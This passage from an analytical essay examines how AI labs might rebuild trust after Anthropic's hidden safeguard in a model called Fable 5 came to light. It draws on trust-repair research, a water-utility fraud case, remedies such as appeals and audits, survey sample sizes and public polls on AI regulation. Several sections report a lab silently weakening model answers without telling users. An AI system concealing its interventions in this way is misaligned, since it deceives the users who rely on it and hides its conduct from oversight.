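Gillespie and Dietz set out four stages of repair. The organisation first acknowledges the failure, expresses regret and announces an investigation. It then works out what went wrong, makes reforms based on the findings, and evaluates those reforms. Gillespie and Dietz advise against a full apology until the diagnosis is complete, because an early explanation may be wrong. Anthropic apologised for its hidden safeguard within two days, but it had little to diagnose because it had designed the safeguard deliberately. A lab facing complaints that its model has got worse, for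 reasons it doesn't yet know, would do better to announce an investigation first.

The reforms also have to be consistent with one another. A lab that labels every safety switch but quietly shortens the model's reasoning at busy times gives users conflicting evidence about whether to trust it. *Repairing Trust in Organizations* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015) identifies six mechanisms for restoring trust and concludes that no single one is enough.

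### A water company after a fraud

Experiments on trust repair last an hour or two, but a company may need years to repair trust. *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* (Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, 2014) stud ​ies Severn Trent Water, a British utility that gave its regulator, Ofwat, false performance data between 2000 and 2005. Ofwat used such data to decide how much the company could charge.

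In 2004 an employee reported that his managers had told him to manipulate figures on leaks and unpaid bills. The board publicly denied the charge and sent Ofwat a heavily edited summary of an internal inquiry. It also put the employee through a disciplinary hearing led by one of the managers he had accused. He took his evidence to a newspaper, and Ofwat later called in the Serious Fraud Office.

A new board took over in February 2005. When more false figures emerged a year later, this time about customer service, the company agreed the terms of an inquiry with Ofwat and handed over incriminating documents as soon as it found them. It volunteered refunds worth £10.6 million, committed £45 million to controlling leaks and accepted a fine of £35.8 million without appeal. In 2008 it pleaded guilty, and the judge halved a further fine to £2 million, partly because the company had cooperated.

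Nine of Severn Trent's performance measures could be compared with those of other water companies. It was in the top quarter of the industry on three of them between 2005 and 2008, and on eight between 2008 and 2010. An industry panel named it Utility of the Year in 2009.

The board's denial failed because an insider had the evidence, although in some experiments denying dishonesty worked better than apologising. An insider could expose a false denial at any lab with hundreds of engineers. The study can't show how much each remedy contributed, because the company changed its leaders, its controls and its attitude to the regulator together. The new board could also blame its predecessors. A lab that keeps its leaders needs outside checks more because it doesn't have that option.

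How far customers' trust recovered is also uncertain. The researchers did not survey customers, but inferred their trust from performance figures, press coverage, documents and interviews with five senior managers and a union official. Households could not switch to another supplier, so staying with the company did not show that they trusted it. Then in 2010 inspectors found fabricated results at a laboratory owned by the same parent company. An AI lab could have a similar problem if it reformed the team behind one hidden safeguard but left other teams free to build hidden safeguards of their own.

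### What the labs have given up

The remedies AI labs have adopted or could adopt differ in how much the lab must give up, and some require a lot from users.

| Remedy | What the lab gives up | What the user has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons returned with refusals | Some secrecy about what its filters cover | Nothing |
| Appeals | Staff time and some authority for its automated systems | A written case and a wait |
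| Trusted access | Some control over dangerous abilities, plus the cost of vetting | Identity, purpose and often an organisation |
| Customer control of data | Its own copy of the records | Storage, encryption keys and staff to review alerts |
| Outside audit | Its position as the only judge of whether it kept its word | Some trust in the auditor |

Giving users a reason for a restriction is the easiest change for a lab to make, so it is weak evidence of honesty. It is useful mainly because it lets people challenge a mistake, which is hard to do when they don't know what they are accused of. In an unverified post on OpenAI's forum, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, the user horiyuko157 described getting a warning after using the company's programming tool for ordinary web pages. The email did not identify the request that had triggered it. A reply suggested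 that a web page editor the user had built might have resembled misuse, and pointed to an appeal form, but warned that details of the detection might not be available.

The user also complained that an AI agent had handled the first review and "just said 'No'". Unless some appeals succeed, the process can't show that a lab is willing to admit mistakes. A lab could publish how many appeals it receives, how many succeed and how long they take. Appeals also need to be quick because restrictions can be short. OpenAI tells developers who have wrongly lost access to contact support if they need it restored before a seven-day period ends, so a decision after that would come too late to help them.

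Specialists gain little from better wording or a slightly more accurate filter, so trusted access offers them more. In August 2026 Anthropic promised biologists a route to its strongest abilities. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. People who took the promise seriously can count this as evidence that Anthropic keeps its word, though its short description of the programme doesn't mention Fable, the model the promise was about.

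The programmes also have drawbacks. A user who has stopped trusting a lab must hand over identity documents and describe her work before the lab will trust her. People without an employer, such as students or independent researchers, may struggle to prove a legitimate purpose. Verification may not be enough, either. OpenAI has two levels of access for security work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, but passing an identity check or being approved for Blue doesn't give access to the specialist models, which need separate approval. To use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model, customers must also list the internet addresses they will connect from.

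Privacy protections can also cause more interruptions. OpenAI can suspend any customer, and it additionally blocks individual requests from organisations with zero data retention. That makes sense if the company has fewer records to review later, but a security firm that protects its clients' data this way may have more requests fail.

Trusted access is therefore mainly a remedy for a competence violation. It helps people whose work the filter misjudged, but it is little evidence of whether the lab hides things, because a dishonest lab would also want to sell its best model to verified professionals. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let customers hold their own monitoring records, which is stronger evidence because the lab gives up control of records it could otherwise misuse.

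An outside audit comes closest to the factory inspections in the Japanese experiments. To check Anthropic's promise of a notice for every intervention, an auditor could draw 3,000 interventions at random from the company's logs. If all of them had notices, the auditor could be 95% confident that the company omitted fewer than about one notice in 1,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Because this covers only logged interventions, the auditor would also need to inspect the software that Anthropic runs and send its own test requests.

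An audit would persuade more people if the auditor could impose a penalty. Nakayachi and Watabe cite a survey on nuclear power in which the only measure that substantially raised trust in a plant was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut it down. A lab could give an auditor the power to publish findings without the lab's approval, or agree in advance to refund customers if the auditor found a hidden intervention.

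None of the main changes in 2026 was purely voluntary. Anthropic made its hidden safeguard visible after a public outcry and changed its storage rule after customers objected. No regulator ordered either change, so both fall somewhere between the two versions the Japanese students read. Anthropic could still add something nobody has demanded, as Severn Trent tried to do with its refunds.

### Why use can rise while trust stays low

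The usage and cancellation figures a lab already has can mislead it about whether trust has returned after a change in practice, as the fast food experiment shows. Students in that experiment rated the chain's motives and how much they intended to eat there, both on five-point scales.

| What students read | Ratings of motives | Intention to eat there |
|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 2.48 | 3.33 |
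| Imposed inspections | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Voluntary inspections | 3.35 | 3.73 |

Imposed inspections made students as willing to return as voluntary inspections did, although the imposed ones hardly improved opinions of the company. It isn't clear why inspections made students willing to return, because those who read about them did not expect fewer incidents in future.

A user can have a good reason to rely on a lab she distrusts. After the apology in the worked example, she is only 32% sure that the lab is honest. She also thinks an honest lab hides a downgrade 5% of the time and a dishonest one 50%, so the chance that this lab will hide the next one is:

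0.324 × 0.05 + 0.676 × 0.50 ≈ 35%

Suppose a government then orders inspections, with fines so heavy that even a dishonest lab would hide only 5% of downgrades. Her estimate of the chance that a downgrade will be hidden falls to 5%, and she may well renew her subscription. But she is still only 32% sure that the lab is honest, and if the inspections end, she will again put the chance of a downgrade being hidden at 35%. In *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018) distinguish trustworthiness from compliance, which they define as good conduct under observation and threat of punishment.

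Usage also depends on price and quality. Axios reported that on 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a better version of Fable, cut the price by 75% for reusing text the model had already processed, reduced safety interventions and announced new privacy protections. If usage rose that month, the total alone wouldn't show whether customers trusted the company more or liked the lower price.

Someone may cancel because she distrusts the lab, because her project ended or because a rival released a better model, so cancellations alone don't show how many users distrust the lab. Asking people why they left helps, though some will give the easiest answer.

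Some behaviour is better evidence of trust because it exposes customers to harm they can't easily detect. A lab could track how many customers leave optional data storage switched on. It could also ask customers whether they use its model for confidential work, how often they check the model's answers against another company's, and what share of their AI work they do with it. A firm may keep its subscription but move its most sensitive projects elsewhere, and subscriber numbers would not show this.

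### Asking people directly

To measure trust separately from use, a survey should distinguish the company from the model and cover ability, benevolence and integrity as well as willingness to depend on the lab. For integrity, it might ask how far people agree that the company would tell them if it had limited an answer. For willingness to depend, it might ask whether they would give the model confidential material if they could not check what the company did with it.

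Labs need to adapt existing questionnaires. Tiina Kahkonen of LUT University helped develop a scale for measuring trust repair, but it is for employees. People who know little about a company may not distinguish its honesty from its goodwill. In Nakayachi and Watabe's study, students answered questions about the two so similarly that the researchers combined them. A lab should check whether its own users distinguish them before reporting that only one has recovered.

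The lab also has to decide what counts as recovery. *How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022), a review of four decades of research, defines trust repair as any increase above the level just after the violation, and complete repair as a return to the level before it. If average trust falls from 5.0 to 3.5 and then rises to 4.4, the lab has repaired 60% of the loss. It can calculate this only if it surveyed users before the dispute, so it needs to measure trust regularly, including when nothing is wrong.

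The same review groups explanations of how trust is repaired into three kinds. Attributional explanations concern what people conclude about the violator, social ones concern restoring balance in the relationship through acts such as penance, and structural ones concern rules and incentives that make another breach less likely. A survey could include questions about each. If users think Anthropic now has strong reasons to send notices but still doubt its character, the structural repair has worked but the attributional repair has not.

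Surveys of current customers can also show a recovery that never happened. Suppose 800 customers rate their trust at 5 and 200 rate it at 2, for an average of 4.4. If 150 of the distrustful ones cancel, the average among those who remain rises to 4.8, although nobody has changed their mind. The lab needs to keep surveying the people who left, or at least keep their last answers in the average.

A lab should also keep repeating its survey for at least several months, because in the money game described earlier, the effect of lies became clear only after several rounds.

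### How many people to ask

Small surveys can't detect small changes. Suppose a lab surveys different people before and after a remedy and wants to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people it needs in each wave is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 390

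The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the change, small changes take far more people to detect than large ones. Detecting a drop of 0.8 standard deviations takes only about 25 people per wave. A survey large enough to show the damage from a scandal may therefore be far too small to track the last part of the recovery.

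Asking the same people twice requires a smaller sample. If their two answers correlate at 0.6, about 160 people are enough. But some may drop out, and asking about trust again may remind the others of the dispute.

A lab also can't treat a nonsignificant difference as proof that trust has returned. With 100 people in each wave, the margin of error on the change is about 0.28 standard deviations. Even if the two averages are identical, trust could still be a quarter of a standard deviation below its original level. The lab should decide in advance the largest remaining loss it will count as recovery, and survey enough people to rule out anything larger.

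Random sampling can miss the people with the most reason for distrust. Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard would affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so a random survey of 390 organisations would probably include none of those affected. The company would have to use its records to find them. An outside researcher would be a better choice to survey them, because customers who think a lab secretly weakened their answers may not speak freely to it.

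### Comparing affected and unaffected users

A lab can separate a remedy's effect from other changes by comparing users the restriction affected with similar users it did not. Suppose trust among the affected users rises from 4.0 to 4.6 after the remedy, while trust among the others rises from 4.9 to 5.3 because a better model came out. The lab can attribute only the extra 0.2 points to the remedy.

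This comparison takes more people. If the lab draws a new sample each time, it needs about 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in all, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two changes.

It also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That may be false, because people surveyed when they are angriest tend to calm down whatever the lab does. In addition, many people who never triggered the Fable 5 safeguard read about it and wondered about their own results. If their trust also fell and then recovered, the comparison would understate both the damage and the repair, so the survey should ask what people had heard about the safeguard.

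A lab can get clearer evidence of whether some remedies restore trust by introducing them to randomly chosen groups of users at different times. For example, when it refuses requests, it could give a random half of the affected users a specific reason and a quick appeal, give the rest the same a month later, and compare the two groups during that month. It should not test an honest notice against a hidden intervention this way, because that would repeat the concealment that damaged trust.

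### Evidence from the 2026 disputes

The published results mostly describe what Anthropic changed. When Anthropic announced the fall in biology fallbacks, it gave no figures on how many biology users came back or what they thought of the company. Axios's report on the September release also has no data on usage, cancellations or trust. In it, Joseph Perla says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, but his remark doesn't show whether they changed their minds after the new version came out.

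Because Anthropic is introducing its new data safeguards in phases, it could learn more about whether they restore trust. It could survey customers when they apply and again some months after they get access, and compare them with applicants who are still waiting. Both groups would have wanted the safeguards, which removes one obvious difference between them. The comparison would be fairer if Anthropic chose at random which eligible applicants to admit first, because otherwise the largest or angriest customers might get access before the others.

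## What these disputes do to public support for safety work

A lab that wins back its own customers may still have weakened support for safety work elsewhere. Legislators are more likely to pass AI rules if voters want them, and researchers are more likely to work on AI's dangers if they think the dangers are real. Both could become less likely if enough people decide that labs use safety as an excuse.

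### The feared chain of events

The argument has four steps:

1. A lab restricts its product in the name of safety, and people notice that the restriction also serves the lab.
2. They stop giving the lab credit for good faith.
3. They extend their suspicion to AI safety as a cause, and conclude that warnings about dangerous AI are a sales pitch or a way to hold back competitors.
4. They become less willing to support safety rules or research.

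Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI policy, stated the third step most clearly. In a post that Goldman quotes, he wrote that Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard greatly raised the standing of the view that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". He was describing an argument that would gain support, and did not say he had come to believe it.

Nathan Lambert made a different charge when he called Anthropic "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". He argued in Interconnects that people outside the leading labs help keep AI safe by spreading and understanding it, so weakening their tools makes everyone less safe. He also wrote that he had built his career on wanting the arrival of very powerful AI to go well. Someone persuaded by Lambert would think less of Anthropic but might care about safety as much as before.

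In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the business writer Ben Thompson describes a slower process, in which Anthropic repeatedly cites safety to explain decisions that also happen to help its business, and each one gives cynics more reason to doubt its motives. Thompson thinks the company sincerely believes its warnings. He expects it to restrict outside developers' access next, again in the name of safety.

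Around the time of the launch, Anthropic also called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anyone who thought the company had weakened Fable 5 to hold back competitors could easily see the same motive in that proposal.

### Most people already doubted the companies

For the general public, the first two steps largely describe opinions people held before the dispute. In November 2025, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) asked likely voters whether they trusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety". Only 12% did, and 70% distrusted them. Demand Progress is an advocacy group, but the question is fairly neutral. So few people trusted the labs to begin with that a dispute in June 2026 could not have reduced their number much.

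Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States over a year. Net trust is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. xAI fell the most, by 5.5 points, while Google's Gemini gained six. These changes could have many causes besides safety restrictions, and reported use of AI kept rising.

Suspicion of the companies' motives extends to the rules they propose. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a survey, begun nine days after Fable 5's launch, in which 43% of respondents said AI companies' own proposals for regulation were mainly designed to help the companies, and only 9% said the public. Ball's fear was realistic, since many Americans already believed something like the argument he described. But without an earlier survey on the same question, nobody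 can tell whether the dispute made the belief more common.

### When one company's conduct damages others

In *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* (2006), Roehm and Tybout found that the damage from a company's scandal spreads more easily to a whole product category if the company is typical of that category. A competitor suffers more if it resembles the company at fault. A competitor can help itself by denying that it has the same fault, but only if people already suspect it. If they don't, the denial can make them suspicious.

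People associate Anthropic with safety more closely than they do most AI companies. If typicality works the same way for causes as for products, a breach of principle at Anthropic would hurt AI safety more than the same act at xAI. Anthropic's history of declaring its principles could also make the breach look worse. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, found that people see more hypocrisy when a company declares its principles before violating them than when it declares them afterwards.

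Environmental claims are a close parallel. *The Spillover Effect of Greenwashing Behaviours* (Wang, Ma and Bai, 2020) found that one brand's greenwashing made people less willing to buy green products from other brands. But shoppers who no longer believe green labels may still want laws against pollution, and may also want laws against false labels.

In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) found that people who read that a climate advocate used a lot of energy at home were less likely to support the policies the advocate recommended. The advocate regained much of the lost credibility by cutting that energy use. This is the best evidence for the fourth step, but it concerns individuals, and most people expect less personal virtue from a company than from a campaigner.

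Other experiments suggest that losing faith in companies could make people more supportive of regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict laws, especially if every company in the industry had joined. If people ask for less regulation because they believe companies are restraining themselves, they may ask for more when they stop believing it.

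The two results are compatible if people judge a rule partly by whom they think it serves. A policy may lose support when a discredited speaker promotes it, because people suspect that the speaker gains from it, while a rule that restrains a discredited company may become more popular. If so, a lab that appears self-serving mostly endangers support for its own restrictions and the laws it campaigns for.

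An experiment in the Verasight survey shows that a sponsor's name can affect support for an AI law. When no sponsor was named, 69% of participants supported a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 64% among those told that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders. That difference is about as large as the margin of error, but among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with an AI lab as the sponsor.

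### Distrust of labs and demand for rules

American surveys consistently find strong support for AI regulation despite widespread distrust of the labs, which suggests that distrust does not reduce support for safety rules. YouGov (2026) asked about regulation in general a few months before Fable 5's launch. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether the government had done enough, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about regulation in general again in the autumn.

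| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | 24–25 November 2025; 2,257 likely voters | Do people trust AI developers to prioritise safety? | 12% trust, 70% distrust |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | How much should AI be regulated? | 48% "much more", 27% "somewhat more" |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026; 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much |
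| Verasight | From 18 June 2026; 1,690 adults | Should AI companies have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems? | 89% agree |
| Navigator Research | Published 21 October 2026 | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

Many people in the Verasight survey are suspicious of companies' proposals and also think companies should have to publish test results. In the sample, 43% think the proposals mainly benefit the companies, and only 11% don't agree that publication should be required. Even if that entire 11% belonged to the suspicious group, at least 32% of the sample, or about three-quarters of the suspicious group, would hold both views.

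Support also holds up when pollsters make people choose between policies. In a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute paired each option with the strongest objection to it (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Required safety standards beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and a temporary ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. The institute advocates AI regulation, and its wording may have helped, but the margins are large.

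People who distrust the labs don't necessarily trust the government. In a CBS News poll, about two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

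All these surveys are American, and opinion differs elsewhere. Morning Consult found that distrust of AI was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI. A dispute over a lab's honesty might therefore lead to less demand for regulation in Britain than in Singapore, or it might just surprise people in Britain less.

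### Did opinion change after June?

The best before-and-after evidence comes from the Annenberg survey, because largely the same people answered it in February and March and again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −2.1 to +7.2 percentage points, so a large national drop is unlikely. Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, the estimated rise was 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +7.1.

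Among heavy AI users, who were the most likely to encounter a restriction, the share who wanted more regulation also rose, from 60% to 63%. This group is smaller, though, and its membership changed between the two surveys.

These figures can't isolate the effect of the hidden safeguard. The second round began four days after the government restricted Fable 5, which may have reassured some people and alarmed others. Few people may have heard about the safeguard. If 5% of adults had, and their support for regulation fell by 20 points, national support would fall by one point, far too little for this survey to detect. The survey can therefore rule out a broad collapse in support but not a sharp drop among a small group.

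### What happens if people think the danger is hype

It is most plausible that these disputes reduce public support for safety work if they change what people believe about AI itself. Bullock and colleagues used their 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to estimate how trust in AI companies and perceived risk each relate to support for slowing AI development. With other factors held constant, support for a slowdown was 0.14 standard deviations higher among people whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation lower, and 0.49 standard deviations lower among people whose perception of risk was one standard deviation lower.

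Suppose, for illustration, that these relationships are causal and a scandal lowers trust in AI companies by half a standard deviation. Support for a slowdown would rise by:

0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 standard deviations

If the scandal also convinced people that the labs had exaggerated the danger, the gain in support for rules could disappear. A fall in perceived risk of about 0.14 standard deviations (0.07 ÷ 0.49) would cancel it, which is a much smaller change than the loss of trust that might produce the gain.

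In the survey, people who trusted AI companies less tended to see more risk from AI (a correlation of −0.39), which is a reason to doubt that scandals make people complacent. A person can think both that a lab lies about its motives and that its product is dangerous. In the autumn of 2026, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the US government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

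Bullock and colleagues also cite research on energy policy, in which people who trusted the fuel industry were less supportive of petrol regulations and people who distrusted industry were more supportive of limits on fossil fuels. These findings are also correlations, and people may distrust companies because they already favour regulation. But the findings are consistent with the AI surveys, and together they suggest that distrust of labs alone is unlikely to turn the public against safety rules.

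### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Safety restrictions can also win support for a lab. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 26 February Anthropic refused to drop these limits. The Pentagon ended its work with the company and called it a supply chain risk, and OpenAI agreed to replace Anthropic in classified systems.

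News outlets reported that consumers rewarded Anthropic, and some of their evidence came from outside the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited data from the app research firm Sensor Tower showing that Claude was the most popular iPhone app from that Saturday and the most popular app on all US phones by Monday. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% on the Saturday, but the starting number may have been small, and people may have organised to leave bad reviews.

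ChatGPT's loss of downloads looks smaller when the rise just before it is counted. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* reports that downloads rose by 14% one day, fell by 13% the next, after OpenAI announced its deal, and fell by another 5% on Sunday. If each figure compares one day with the previous one, downloads ended the weekend about 6% lower than before the rise (1.14 × 0.87 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94).

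On 2 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year, a period that includes several weeks before the refusal. Four days later, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that more than a million people had signed up each day that week. Sign-ups don't show how many people stayed, or whether they trusted Anthropic or had just read about it.

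People also had other reasons to try Claude. It was outside the top 100 free iPhone apps in late January, and the broadcaster KQ2 put it at around number 42 in early February, so it was climbing before the refusal. Anthropic had mocked OpenAI in a Super Bowl advertisement, and updates to Claude had drawn attention on Wall Street. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that some people who left ChatGPT cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Donald Trump. Still, Claude reached first place the day after the Pentagon's announcement, so the dispute probably caused much of the final jump.

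Anthropic lost a government customer over the Pentagon restrictions, which took nothing away from ordinary subscribers. The hidden Fable 5 safeguard made the product worse for some subscribers and may have protected Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic described both as matters of safety, but people could reasonably see the first as a sacrifice and the second as self-interest. The surge is therefore weak evidence that users will reward a refusal or a model switch when they are the ones affected.

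It may have influenced a competitor, however. After the criticism, OpenAI amended its own Pentagon contract to prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, according to IBTimes UK. Customers who punish a lab for having too few restrictions can spread safety commitments through the industry.

Anthropic gained no lasting reputation among the general public as a judge of safety. In June, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe" (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and the rest favoured neither. The government and Anthropic were then in open conflict over Fable 5, and party loyalty affected the answers, with only 9% of Republicans choosing Anthropic. But people can admire a company for refusing a contract and still want someone else to test its products.

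### Developers, researchers and the policy debate

Developers and AI researchers are too few to affect a national poll, but legislators and journalists ask them whether a danger is real and whether a rule would work. Many also build the tools that safety researchers use, or might become safety researchers themselves. According to Navigator Research, the public wants regulation but gives it a lower priority than inflation and the economy. A small group that cares intensely can therefore greatly influence what becomes law.

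Ball, for example, said the reaction to Fable 5 was reinvigorating the coalition that had opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. If he was right, the hidden safeguard helped opponents of regulation organise without changing many people's minds about AI.

Lambert wrote that the launch had similarly given his peers, who build open models that anyone can download and modify, a unanimous sense of motivation and concern. Besides the hidden safeguard, he questioned Anthropic's accusation that Chinese developers had trained their models on Claude's answers, writing that the company had not disclosed enough for people to fully believe its claims. He favours information sharing and joint safety research, so a lab loses an ally on that work if it loses his support, though he may still support safety efforts that Anthropic doesn't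 control.

Some critics objected to one policy without turning against safety work as a whole. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, Ball credited the company with acting quickly and considered its remaining interventions crude but necessary for now. Lambert had never disputed Anthropic's right to impose the visible restrictions. Experts are better placed to separate a policy from the wider cause than people who see only a headline.

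Public posts are also a poor guide to what most developers think, because angry people have more reason to write. Goldman notes that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI at Wharton, wrote about the model's performance without dwelling on its restrictions. A survey of developers would show whether his reaction or Lambert's was more typical.

Hiding a restriction can also weaken a lab's position in arguments with the government. Thompson wrote that the Fable 5 safeguard showed Anthropic was able and willing to alter its models silently to get the policies it wanted, which was close to what the Pentagon had feared. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain label by two votes to one. The Pentagon had decided on the label in March, so the safeguard did not cause it. But Judge Henderson argued in her dissent that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest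 and upfront enforcement of restrictions", a defense that a lab can't use for a restriction it hides.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how a lab's restrictions affect support for safety rules or research. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests how people respond to features of a proposed rule, such as whether it favours safety or innovation and is national or international, but it does not vary what an AI company has done.

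To test whether these disputes reduce public support for safety work, researchers could show people a news story about a fictional lab known for working on safety. One group would read only about a new model. A second would also read that the lab openly limits the model's help with AI research, and a third that the lab hid this limit until users found out. A fourth would read about the hidden limit and that the lab's own staff still use the model without it.

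Participants would then rate the lab's honesty, other labs' honesty and the danger of AI. They would also say whether they supported mandatory outside testing, public funding for safety research and the lab's own restrictions. Because expressing support is easier than paying for it, each participant could also divide a $5 bonus between themselves and a group that researches AI safety.

If the chain is right, the third and fourth groups should see AI as less dangerous and give less to research. If distrust mainly creates demand for outside control, those groups should trust the lab less but support required testing at least as much as the first group. The researchers could also test whether a discredited lab's endorsement reduces support for the testing law by telling some participants that the lab backs it and others that independent experts do.

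The effects on support are likely to be small. By the same formula as for the trust surveys, detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups takes about 1,570 people in each, or nearly 6,300 for all four. Developers are harder to recruit and need a separate sample, because combining them with the public would hide their reaction. With 175 developers in each group, the study could detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

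Researchers could use the Annenberg panel for a cheaper but weaker test after the next dispute. If its interviewers asked people whether they had heard about the restriction, researchers could compare how support for regulation had changed among those who had and those who hadn't. The two groups would differ in other ways, such as how closely they follow AI news, but their earlier answers would at least show how much each group supported regulation before the dispute.
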